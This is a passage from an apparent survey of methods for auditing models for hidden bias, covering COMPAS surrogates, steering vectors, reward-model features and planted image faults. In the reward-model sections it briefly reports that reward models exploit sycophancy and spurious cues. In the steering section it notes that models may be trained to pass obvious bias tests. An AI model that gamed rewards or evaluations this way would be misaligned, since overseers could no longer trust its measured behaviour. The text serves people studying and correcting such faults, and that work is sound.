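The surrogate and the outcome model matched closely on the number of earlier offences, but the surrogate assigned African Americans more risk, and white people less, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to men. For age, the two models' curves matched between 20 and 70 but differed above 70. The surrogate also assigned defendants aged 18 and 19 less risk than the outcomes supported.

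The age and sex results depend on small groups. Only 19% of the defendants were women, 3% were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% (fewer than 35 people) were over 70. Tan and colleagues also suggest a harmless explanation for the result for the youngest defendants. In the outcome data, the effect of being very young depended strongly on other features, such as sex and the seriousness of the charge. If COMPAS cannot represent such combinations, it may have to give all very young people a lower score.

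The fourth data set covered loans made from 2007 to 2011 by Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than for later ones. The surrogate showed the same pattern, but the effect was much smaller. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its model slowly. Some delay was unavoidable, because a lender grading a loan in 2007 could not yet know how many such loans would fail. This method can reveal a pattern that nobody suspected beforehand, which is an advantage over tests that examine one chosen attribute.

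### How far missing features weaken the COMPAS results

The surrogate did not reproduce COMPAS well. Its root mean squared error was 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 10. If scores were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing the average would give an error of about 2.9, so the surrogate would account for only about half of the variation. A random forest did no better, with an error of 2.02. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. This suggests that more people would not have helped much, and that the more likely problem is that the data lack features COMPAS uses.

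Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether a risk score uses information that the auditor lacks. If, for example, COMPAS uses answers about drug use that help to predict reoffending, and the auditor does not have them, the errors of the surrogate and the outcome model will tend to be correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the intervals included zero or came within 0.01 of it.

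The test could miss a feature that harms one group but has no bearing on the outcome. If a model uses such a feature, leaving it out makes the surrogate worse but not the outcome model, so their errors need not be correlated.

COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 variables, but even after adding court records to ProPublica's data, Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. They consider the analysis by Tan and colleagues invalid because a surrogate will use the features it has to make up for missing ones. One missing question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If the answers differ by race, the surrogate's race curve will include their effect.

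The race curve therefore cannot show that COMPAS uses race. The comparison with outcomes is more informative, because the outcome model lacks the same answers. If those answers predicted reoffending as strongly as they affect COMPAS scores, race would stand in for them in both models and the two race curves would be similar. The difference between the curves is some evidence that African Americans received higher scores than the recorded outcomes supported, whichever inputs were responsible. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because the surrogate reproduces COMPAS scores so poorly.

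Rudin and colleagues concluded instead that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. They estimated how COMPAS depends on age, subtracted that part of the score and tried to predict the rest with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of their best method only from 0.520 to 0.506. But a small change in average error is compatible with a substantial difference between groups. About half of the defendants were African American, and by a rough calculation, a difference of 0.24 between them and everyone else would be enough to produce this change. According to Rudin and colleagues' age curve, a defendant's score falls by the same amount over about four years in their twenties.

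### Does a flat race curve rule out bias?

Tan and colleagues argue that a flat race curve in the surrogate indicates that the black-box model has no racial bias, even through other features. This does not follow, as an example with two features shows.

A lender gives 600 points to applicants from one district and 700 to everyone else, and approves those with at least 650. Of 100 black applicants, 80 live in the district. Of 100 white applicants, 20 do. The lender approves 20% of the black applicants and 80% of the white ones, a gap of 60 points. An auditor then trains a surrogate on both district and race, coding each as 1 or 0:

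score = 700 − 100 × district + 0 × black

This reproduces every score exactly, and the race curve is flat. If the auditor leaves out the district, the best surrogate is

score = 680 − 60 × black

Race now has a large effect, even though the lender's model is the same. The flat curve in the first surrogate shows only that race adds nothing once the district is known. The Chicago result has the same limitation. Its surrogate had all eight features that the score uses, so the curve for race would have been flat even if some of those features were strong proxies for race.

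In studies of human decisions, statisticians call this problem included-variable bias. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the past practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. A study that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood. Leaving out a legitimate factor causes the opposite error, omitted-variable bias, and can make a fair decision look discriminatory. Someone therefore has to decide which features are legitimate, since the curves don't show this.

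The algorithm used to fit an additive model can also affect whether a summary shows an effect of race. Chang and colleagues compared two such algorithms for predicting reoffending in the Broward County data. One takes the features in turn, and its model showed a clear effect of race. The other always picks the feature that reduces the error most, and its model showed almost none, because stronger features correlated with race had already absorbed the effect. The two models' overall prediction errors differed by only 0.5%. Tan and colleagues used an algorithm of the first type, which is less likely to hide an effect in this way.

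An auditor can get more from the surrogate by looking at all its curves instead of only the one for race. In an additive model without pair terms, the difference between two groups' average scores is the sum of the differences for each feature:

average score of A − average score of B = Σ (average of hᵢ in A − average of hᵢ in B)

In the example, white applicants score 680 on average and black applicants 620. District accounts for the entire 60-point difference and race for none of it, so district is the feature to investigate. When there are several correlated proxies, however, the way the difference is divided among them can be arbitrary.

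*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a linear surrogate in a similar way. The method sets a candidate's protected features and their proxies to the values of the advantaged group and checks whether the decision would change. Using the advantaged group as the baseline, instead of the average candidate, ensures that the shift is exactly zero when a decision uses none of these features. The auditor still has to list the proxies beforehand.

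### When the outcomes are biased

Distill-and-Compare treats recorded outcomes as the standard, so it cannot detect a bias that the records share with the model. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 200 in one group and 100 in the other. A model that predicts a risk of 20% for the first group and 10% for the second matches the records. The surrogate and the outcome model then have the same curves.

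Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the COMPAS outcomes may reflect past discrimination against African Americans. If police were more likely to arrest African Americans for the same conduct, the records overstate their risk, and COMPAS overstated it by more than the curves suggest.

Outcome data can also contain simple mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica applied a two-year limit to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. This raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error has little effect on some measures, such as false positive rates, but it changes the overall reoffending rate with which a score is compared.

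Comparing group averages can mislead an auditor even when the outcomes are accurate. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have a chance of either 95% or 50%, and black applicants either 99% or 50%. Approved black borrowers will repay more often, so the bank seems to have held them to a higher standard, although it applied the same cutoff to all applicants.

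Their own method estimates each person's risk from all available features, including race, then compares how often each group receives a given decision at the same level of risk. They also calculate how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. In 2.2 million police stops in New York, they found that officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one. The disparities were much larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for every feature, as expected if some of those features were proxies for race.

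### Counting features in local explanations

PreCoF looks for proxies by combining many local explanations. The developer trains a model without the protected attribute and takes everyone to whom it gives the unfavourable class. For each person, a program changes one feature at a time to a set of common values and records whether the classification changes. For each feature j, it then calculates

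PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, unprotected group)

where CoF is the share of a group's rejected members for whom changing feature j alone would reverse the decision.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with five boys and five girls. A model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts that four girls will fail, and it would predict a pass for all four if they attended School 1. It predicts that three boys will fail, and changing schools would alter the prediction for only one of them. The value for school is therefore 4/4 − 1/3, or about 67%. The pupils' hobbies are more closely linked to sex than their schools are, but the value for hobby is zero because hobby is not an input to the model. An older measure, the share of the gap that disappears after controlling for a feature, would attribute the whole gap to hobbies, and a developer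 could use that result to excuse the model.

The table shows the feature with the highest value in each of five real data sets. The last three columns give the gap in positive rates, in percentage points, for models trained with the protected attribute, without it, and with neither the attribute nor the top feature.

| Data set and groups | Top feature | Gap with attribute | Gap without attribute | Gap without both |
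|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes, men and women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia, locals and foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| US communities, non-black and black | Share of children born to never-married parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pupils, boys and girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law students, white and non-white | Admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

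The Catalan figure of 11.9 is doubtful, because the paper gives the two groups' rates as 81.2% and 75.2%, which differ by only 6 points. National group is still an obvious proxy for being foreign. In the income and community data, removing the top feature hardly changed the gap, probably because the model could use other features with similar information. In the income data, for instance, the value "husband" in another column applies only to men.

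A feature with a low PreCoF value may still contribute to discrimination. Among the law students, almost every feature had a higher count for white people, because rejected white people were closer to the cutoff and a single change was more often enough to reverse the decision. Non-white people tended to need several changes at once, which PreCoF does not test.

This would be a serious limitation with behavioural data, which Goethals and colleagues left for later work. Facebook users in the study described earlier had to hide about seven likes on average to escape an inference, so changing one like would usually leave the prediction unchanged. Changing a whole metafeature might work better, but this has not been tested.

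*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) lets several features change together and measures how often the changes that would reverse a decision also make a person resemble a member of another group. This happened much more often for women and non-white people than for men and white people, even with accurate classifiers that did not have the protected attribute as an input.

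### Changing gender and race inside a language model

An auditor can test a language model by replacing "male" with "female" in an application and seeing whether the answer changes. But an application may suggest a person's sex in many other ways, and nobody can list them all. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) therefore changes the model's internal activity instead of the text.

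A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers. From sentences with many or few signs of gender, Cyberey and colleagues calculated a steering vector, a direction in these numbers that corresponds to gender. They then removed explicit gender words from the applications and altered the numbers as follows:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here h is the original list, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to unit length, and v is the same vector scaled to a length that suits the model. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal already in the application. Adding λv then inserts a chosen amount, with λ ranging from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The model's sensitivity is the slope of its output against λ.

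In one task, the models judged 1,000 German loan applicants. When Cyberey and colleagues changed only the explicit gender word, Llama-3.1-8B was 0.7 points less likely to predict bad credit for women than for men. Steering gave a difference of 5.1 points in the same direction. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, changing the word suggested a bias of 1.1 points against women, but steering suggested a bias of 3.7 points against men. The two methods use different scales, because the steering slope measures the change from neutral to one end of the range, while the word change compares the two ends.

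Steering alters a model's internals and could create an effect that never occurs with real text, but two findings give the credit result good support. When first names that are almost exclusively male or female replaced gender words, the difference was 4.3 points for Llama, close to the result from steering, and 1.8 points for Fin-Llama3, again against men. Steering also left the influence of other inputs, such as credit history, almost unchanged.

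The judicial result is less certain. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one utterance, written in either African American or mainstream white English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often. Steering it towards the representation of black speakers raised convictions by 19.7 points, but a steering vector from another data set raised them by only 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points.

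These results could all be correct if the models respond differently to a racial label and to a way of speaking. Cyberey and colleagues also mention the risk that developers have trained the models to do well on obvious tests of bias. But the first race vector came from dialect samples, so it may partly represent informal language instead of race. In two other tasks, university admissions and medical questions, most models showed differences of less than one point, so steering does not reveal large biases in every task.

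The method requires access to the model's internals, and the auditor has to choose in advance which attribute to test. It also does not identify which phrases in an application signal gender, so a developer who finds that the model depends on gender still has to search for these proxies.

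## Does the approach work on models trained on human preferences or long transaction histories?

When someone compares two chatbot answers and picks one, the choice is a small recorded action, much like a page like or a purchase. Large collections of such choices are therefore behavioural data. Developers use them to train reward models, which score the answers of a language model. The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

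P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, so a fault in the reward model can spread to the chatbot.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists length, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) among the spurious correlations that reward models often exploit. Reward models can also exploit artificial cues. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), researchers added the stock opening "Sure, here is the response:" to training data. A standard reward model trained on the altered data was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained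 on the original data.

A rule about single words could detect that opening, but flattery can be worded in many ways. A summary of a reward model therefore needs features that correspond to ideas, whatever words express them.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces readable features

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the list in terms of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares these features to tags.

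Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use this version:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns the embedding e into feature values z. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. The second line computes ê, an approximation of the embedding, from the few values that remain. Training adjusts the tables W and the constants b to reduce the error ‖e − ê‖². Since only k features can be active at once, each has to capture something that recurs across many texts.

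A language model names each feature by comparing texts where the feature is strongly active with texts where it is weak, and describing the difference in a phrase such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". A second language model then applies the phrase to other texts to check that it picks out those where the feature is active.

Named features can serve as metafeatures, like the groups of pages that Ramon and colleagues derived by matrix factorisation. A single feature can cover every way of expressing surprise, so it applies to more texts than any one word.

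### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues used these features to find which properties of a text correlate with its label. They trained an autoencoder on a collection of texts, fitted a regression that kept only the 20 most useful features, and had a language model name them. They used 200,000 restaurant reviews with star ratings, 114,000 speeches by members of the US Congress, and pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random.

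On texts kept out of training, 45 of the 60 named features were statistically significantly associated with the label after controlling for the others. The best of three rival methods produced 24 such features. Headlines that mentioned surprise or embarrassment got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question or described good deeds for a community got fewer.

A name is useful only if it matches its feature closely, and Movva and colleagues proved how closely. Let S be the difference in the average label between texts with and without something, for a label between 0 and 1. Then

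S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the name or without the feature)

Suppose a feature separates the labels by 0.25, and its name matches it with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.95. If the feature and its name are each absent from at least 95% of texts, δ is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, so the name separates the labels by at least 0.14. With a precision of 0.70, δ rises to 0.32, and the formula no longer guarantees that the name separates the labels at all.

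These results are correlations. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a difference in clicks within a pair comes from the headlines, but two headlines usually differ in several ways at once. The results also describe readers' behaviour rather than a trained model's. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction, and its software links the features to a classifier's predictions and errors instead. Fitting the regression to a model's outputs, as in rule extraction, would also link the features to the model's behaviour.

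### What preference data contain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied the method to seven collections of human preferences. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one embedding from the other and trained an autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. They then estimated how each feature was related to people's choices:

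P(people choose A) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here z_j is how much more of feature j answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Including ℓ separates each feature's effect from the effect of length.

The table compares how well the named features and a reward model predicted people's choices on five collections. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as a share of the reward model's improvement.

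| Source of the choices | AUC, named features | AUC, reward model | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM, conversations on contentious topics | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment, answers written to reflect diverse values | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit, votes on comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF, choices about helpful and harmless answers | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

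A few readable features predict people's choices in LMArena almost as well as a reward model with three billion parameters, but in HH-RLHF they miss most of what the reward model has learned. Neither result measures fidelity to the reward model, because two models can predict people's choices equally well and still disagree about many pairs of responses.

The features revealed several patterns a developer would want to know about. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. When the researchers read the pairs with the strongest refusals, they found that people had often chosen an unsafe answer over a correct refusal.

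In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. This was probably because the prompts were often about something else, such as building a website, and the advice about sustainability was irrelevant. Hostility to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it, and held-out pairs from the same collection would not reveal this spurious pattern.

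The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so combining the three trains the reward model on conflicting preferences. People within one dataset also disagree. Most participants in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and the strength of this preference varied with age, sex and education. A single reward model would tend to apply the majority's preference to everyone.

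### How far to trust the named features

Two checks support the feature names. Some participants in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features had names that matched their activity to a statistically significant degree, compared with 12.7 when Movva and colleagues used individual numbers from the embeddings instead of autoencoder features.

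The match between a name and its feature can be statistically significant but still weak. The average correlation was 0.33 across all 32 features, including those the researchers later discarded. A perfect correlation was impossible because the judge could only answer "more in A", "more in B" or "neither", but a name clearly captures only part of what activates its feature. The researchers advise treating names as a starting point and reading the underlying pairs.

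*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a simpler method, in which a language model proposes principles directly from the pairs. In a comparison on five collections, 28 of the 50 principles it produced were significantly related to people's choices, compared with 43 of 50 autoencoder features. The simpler method also missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. But when the researchers tested the principles and features together on a collection about safety, eight principles were significant and only four features were, so a developer might use both methods.

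Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. They did test whether the refusal pattern affects a reward model, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the pattern was strongest and retraining the model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would give 25%, and its scores on other abilities hardly changed.

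So the summary had found training examples that matter. The test does not isolate refusal as the cause, because the swapped answers differ in other ways too. Swapping also removes 1,000 bad examples and adds 1,000 good ones at the same time, so deleting the pairs would have shown more clearly how much harm they had done. Even so, the test goes further than Ravuru and Srivastava's search for cues in preference data, which involved no reward model.

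### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A summary of preference data can miss a bias that a reward model got from somewhere else. Most reward models start as general language models already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families of language models differ systematically in the values they reward. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models using the same source and amount of preference data.

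Finding such biases requires examining the reward model itself. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that a language model handles as a unit, and each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The resulting list covers every possible one-token answer to this question.

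Two models from the same developer gave very different lists. The first had "love" and "wonder" near the top, and its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The second had "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. But "blacks" was also near the bottom of the first list, and "homosexuals" was second from last on the other.

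The researchers then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but averaged 6,591st across the ten models. The website's users are not a representative sample, and the models agreed only moderately with the human ranking overall (a rank correlation of 0.29). Part of the gap might also arise because the models give low scores to any group of people described as the greatest thing ever. Scoring the names of many groups in the same sentence would help to settle this.

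Another result suggests that some models penalise a group's name whatever the question. Christian and colleagues used a search program to find short strings of tokens that one model scored extremely low. "Jews" appeared in such strings both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. They suspect that names of groups often appear in the unsafe answers that people reject, so the model learns to avoid the names themselves. Toxicity classifiers have a similar fault, but the researchers did not test their explanation on the training data.

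The evidence of reliance here is direct, because the question stays the same and only the answer changes. But Movva and colleagues doubt that results from one-word answers extend to ordinary conversations, where a group's name is one word among hundreds.

Some newer methods examine full answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, used a program to propose reasons for the scores, and tested those reasons on edited answers. Six general patterns remained, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on examples that targeted these patterns made the reward model less sensitive to them. *SteerRM* (2026) needs no retraining. It compares differently formatted versions of the same answer to find the autoencoder features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features inside the reward model. A developer has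 to suspect formatting already, so the method corrects a known fault but does not search for new ones.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

The clearest demonstration that readable features can help correct a model is an experiment on biographies. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that used only gender would have scored perfectly on held-out data from the same source.

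The classifier was built on a small language model, and the researchers had sparse autoencoders for its internal activity. They estimated how much the classifier's output would change if each autoencoder feature were set to zero, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. They then read example texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the occupation, and set those to zero.

The table shows the results, in percent, on new biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal.

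| Classifier | Accuracy on occupation | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retrained classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though its training data included no biographies of male nurses or female professors. The researchers could not do the same with the language model's individual neurons because almost none were interpretable.

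Removing the features changed the classifier's answers, which is evidence that the classifier relied on them. The experiment is weaker evidence that a reader would discover an unknown fault, because the researchers had created the link with gender and knew what to look for. Real data also rarely contain such a perfect cue. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a way of selecting features that needs less computation. Its results were comparable and sometimes slightly better, but the researchers again searched specifically for features related to gender.

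### Results against sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks. Each classifier used the internal activity of a language model, either directly or through an autoencoder. Adding autoencoders to the simpler methods already available slightly lowered average performance when data was plentiful, and did not improve it when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Autoencoder features also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

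The names did help to explain some failures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one of the eight features the classifier used was for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without autoencoders could identify spurious correlations and poor-quality data about as well.

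Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether the features reflect anything inside the model. They fixed parts of some autoencoders at or near random values, so that those parts could learn little or nothing. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Readable names are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

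In another test, the researchers generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost all the features they recovered were very common. If the same happens with real data, a summary could leave out a fault that affects few cases and still seem to describe the data well.

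Movva and colleagues used one of those three types of autoencoder on preference data, although with only 32 broad features. Their conclusions also depend less on what the autoencoder found, because they checked the feature names against new pairs of answers. A name that predicts people's choices in those pairs is informative even if the feature behind it is partly arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues' objection is more serious for someone who wants to know how a model works internally.

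Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. This would reconcile most of the results, but the five researchers also developed the headline method, and the finding that simpler methods can spot spurious correlations counts against their argument. Two studies from 2026 leave the question open. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that named features make strong detectors of AI-written text. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, a new training method made autoencoder features more reliable on unfamiliar data, but classifiers that used the language model's activations directly still did better.

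### Long transaction histories

Since 2025, banks and payment firms have described large models trained on customers' transaction histories. These models turn each history into a list of numbers. In principle, a firm could summarise such a model in the same way, by using an autoencoder to rewrite each list as a few features and then fitting a small tree or regression to reproduce the model's fraud or credit decisions from those features.

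The experiments in this section all used text, so they do not show that the approach would work on transaction histories. Features in this kind of data would probably be harder to name. A language model can read two answers and describe how they differ, but the important pattern in hundreds of payments may be their timing, their order or a gradual change in their amounts. A name such as "regular small transfers" could also hide the fact that a feature is a proxy for customers' backgrounds. If most people who make such transfers are recent immigrants sending money home, an analyst would learn this only by comparing the feature with data on those backgrounds.

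Testing whether a model relies on a feature would be easier in one respect, because a firm can delete or change payments in a record and run the model again. But it is hard to keep the edited record realistic. If an analyst deletes someone's rent payments, the person may appear to have stopped paying rent, and a good credit model should respond to that. Setting the feature to zero inside the model, as Marks and colleagues did, avoids editing the record but requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors seldom have.

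Even in the earlier study of personality and spending, where the models used only summary figures for each person, short rules missed about half of the people the models classified as high on a trait. A model trained on the full sequence of payments can use patterns that those figures leave out, so a firm would have to measure again how closely short rules match the model's classifications before relying on them.

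## Do people using explanations find faults they were not told about?

A summary of a model exposes a fault only if its reader recognises the fault. Published successes are weak evidence that readers do, because the author usually knew about the fault beforehand. The researchers who removed gender from the occupation classifier had created the link with gender themselves, and the team that traced Google's flu errors to "rsv" already knew which weeks had gone wrong. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to the "happy" clips in a collection of emotional speech, which raised a model's AUC for that emotion from 0.761 to 0.943. They then used an explanation method to look for the coughs. Such a test can show that an explanation contains evidence of the coughs, but not that someone who had not been told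 about them would notice it.

Failures are also less likely to be published. A developer who reads a page of rules, notices nothing wrong and releases a faulty model doesn't know there is a failure to report. The number of published successes is therefore weak evidence of how often the approach works.

In a stronger test, researchers plant a fault in a model without telling the people who read its explanations. Because the researchers know the fault is there, they can count how often readers miss it as well as how often they find it. They also need a sound model for comparison, since a reader who rejected every model would catch every fault.

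### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the fullest test of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models on three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. In each task they altered the training images of one class. In the hand data, for example, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. A model can do well on such X-rays by using the added signal instead of the bones.

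To check that a model really relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = P( f(x with signal) = j | f(x without signal) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the model assigns to image x, and j is the class whose training images carried the signal. Suppose a model puts 1,000 untagged X-rays in age groups other than pre-puberty. If pasting in the tag moves 900 of them to the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

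The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered most in classifying one image. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as the wrist, which the user defines with example images. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the classification of one image. Only concept activation describes a whole class; the other two are local explanations.

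For heat maps, the researchers used three measures of visual similarity:

- **Known fault:** how closely the faulty model's map of an image with the signal resembles an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown fault:** how closely the faulty model's map of an image without the signal resembles the normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because a developer who has no image with the signal would see nothing unusual.
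- **False alarm:** how closely the two models' maps resemble each other when the image contains the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model would also seem to rely on the signal.

The researchers treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Heat map method | Tag: known fault | Tag: unknown fault | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known fault | Blur: unknown fault | Blur: false alarm |
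|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but none of them highlighted the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. The similarity between the normal model's maps of tagged X-rays and the ideal map for the faulty model was 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the model relied on it.

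The values for unknown faults are harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps for both models, so it did not reveal the fault. The other three methods gave considerably different maps, but a developer with only one model has nothing to compare them with. Two separately trained models may also produce different maps even when neither has a fault.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur even then. When they tested only parts of the hand that radiologists normally examine, the faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. Training point ranking returned tagged training images, but a user had to start from a tagged image and notice what the results had in common.

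### What 200 participants decided

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions of a dog-breed model, either alone or with one kind of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

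| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who had not been told about the signals did not reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they used. Among those who had been told, only people using concept activation rejected it, and only when the signal was visible; people using heat maps did not.

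Somewhat encouragingly, even without any warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations may have made the first group uneasy without giving them enough reason to reject the model. Training point ranking probably made people more cautious in general, since those who saw it gave both models a 3. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support stronger conclusions.

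### Replacing the reader with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they used a trained classifier instead of people to judge from an explanation whether the model behind it was faulty.

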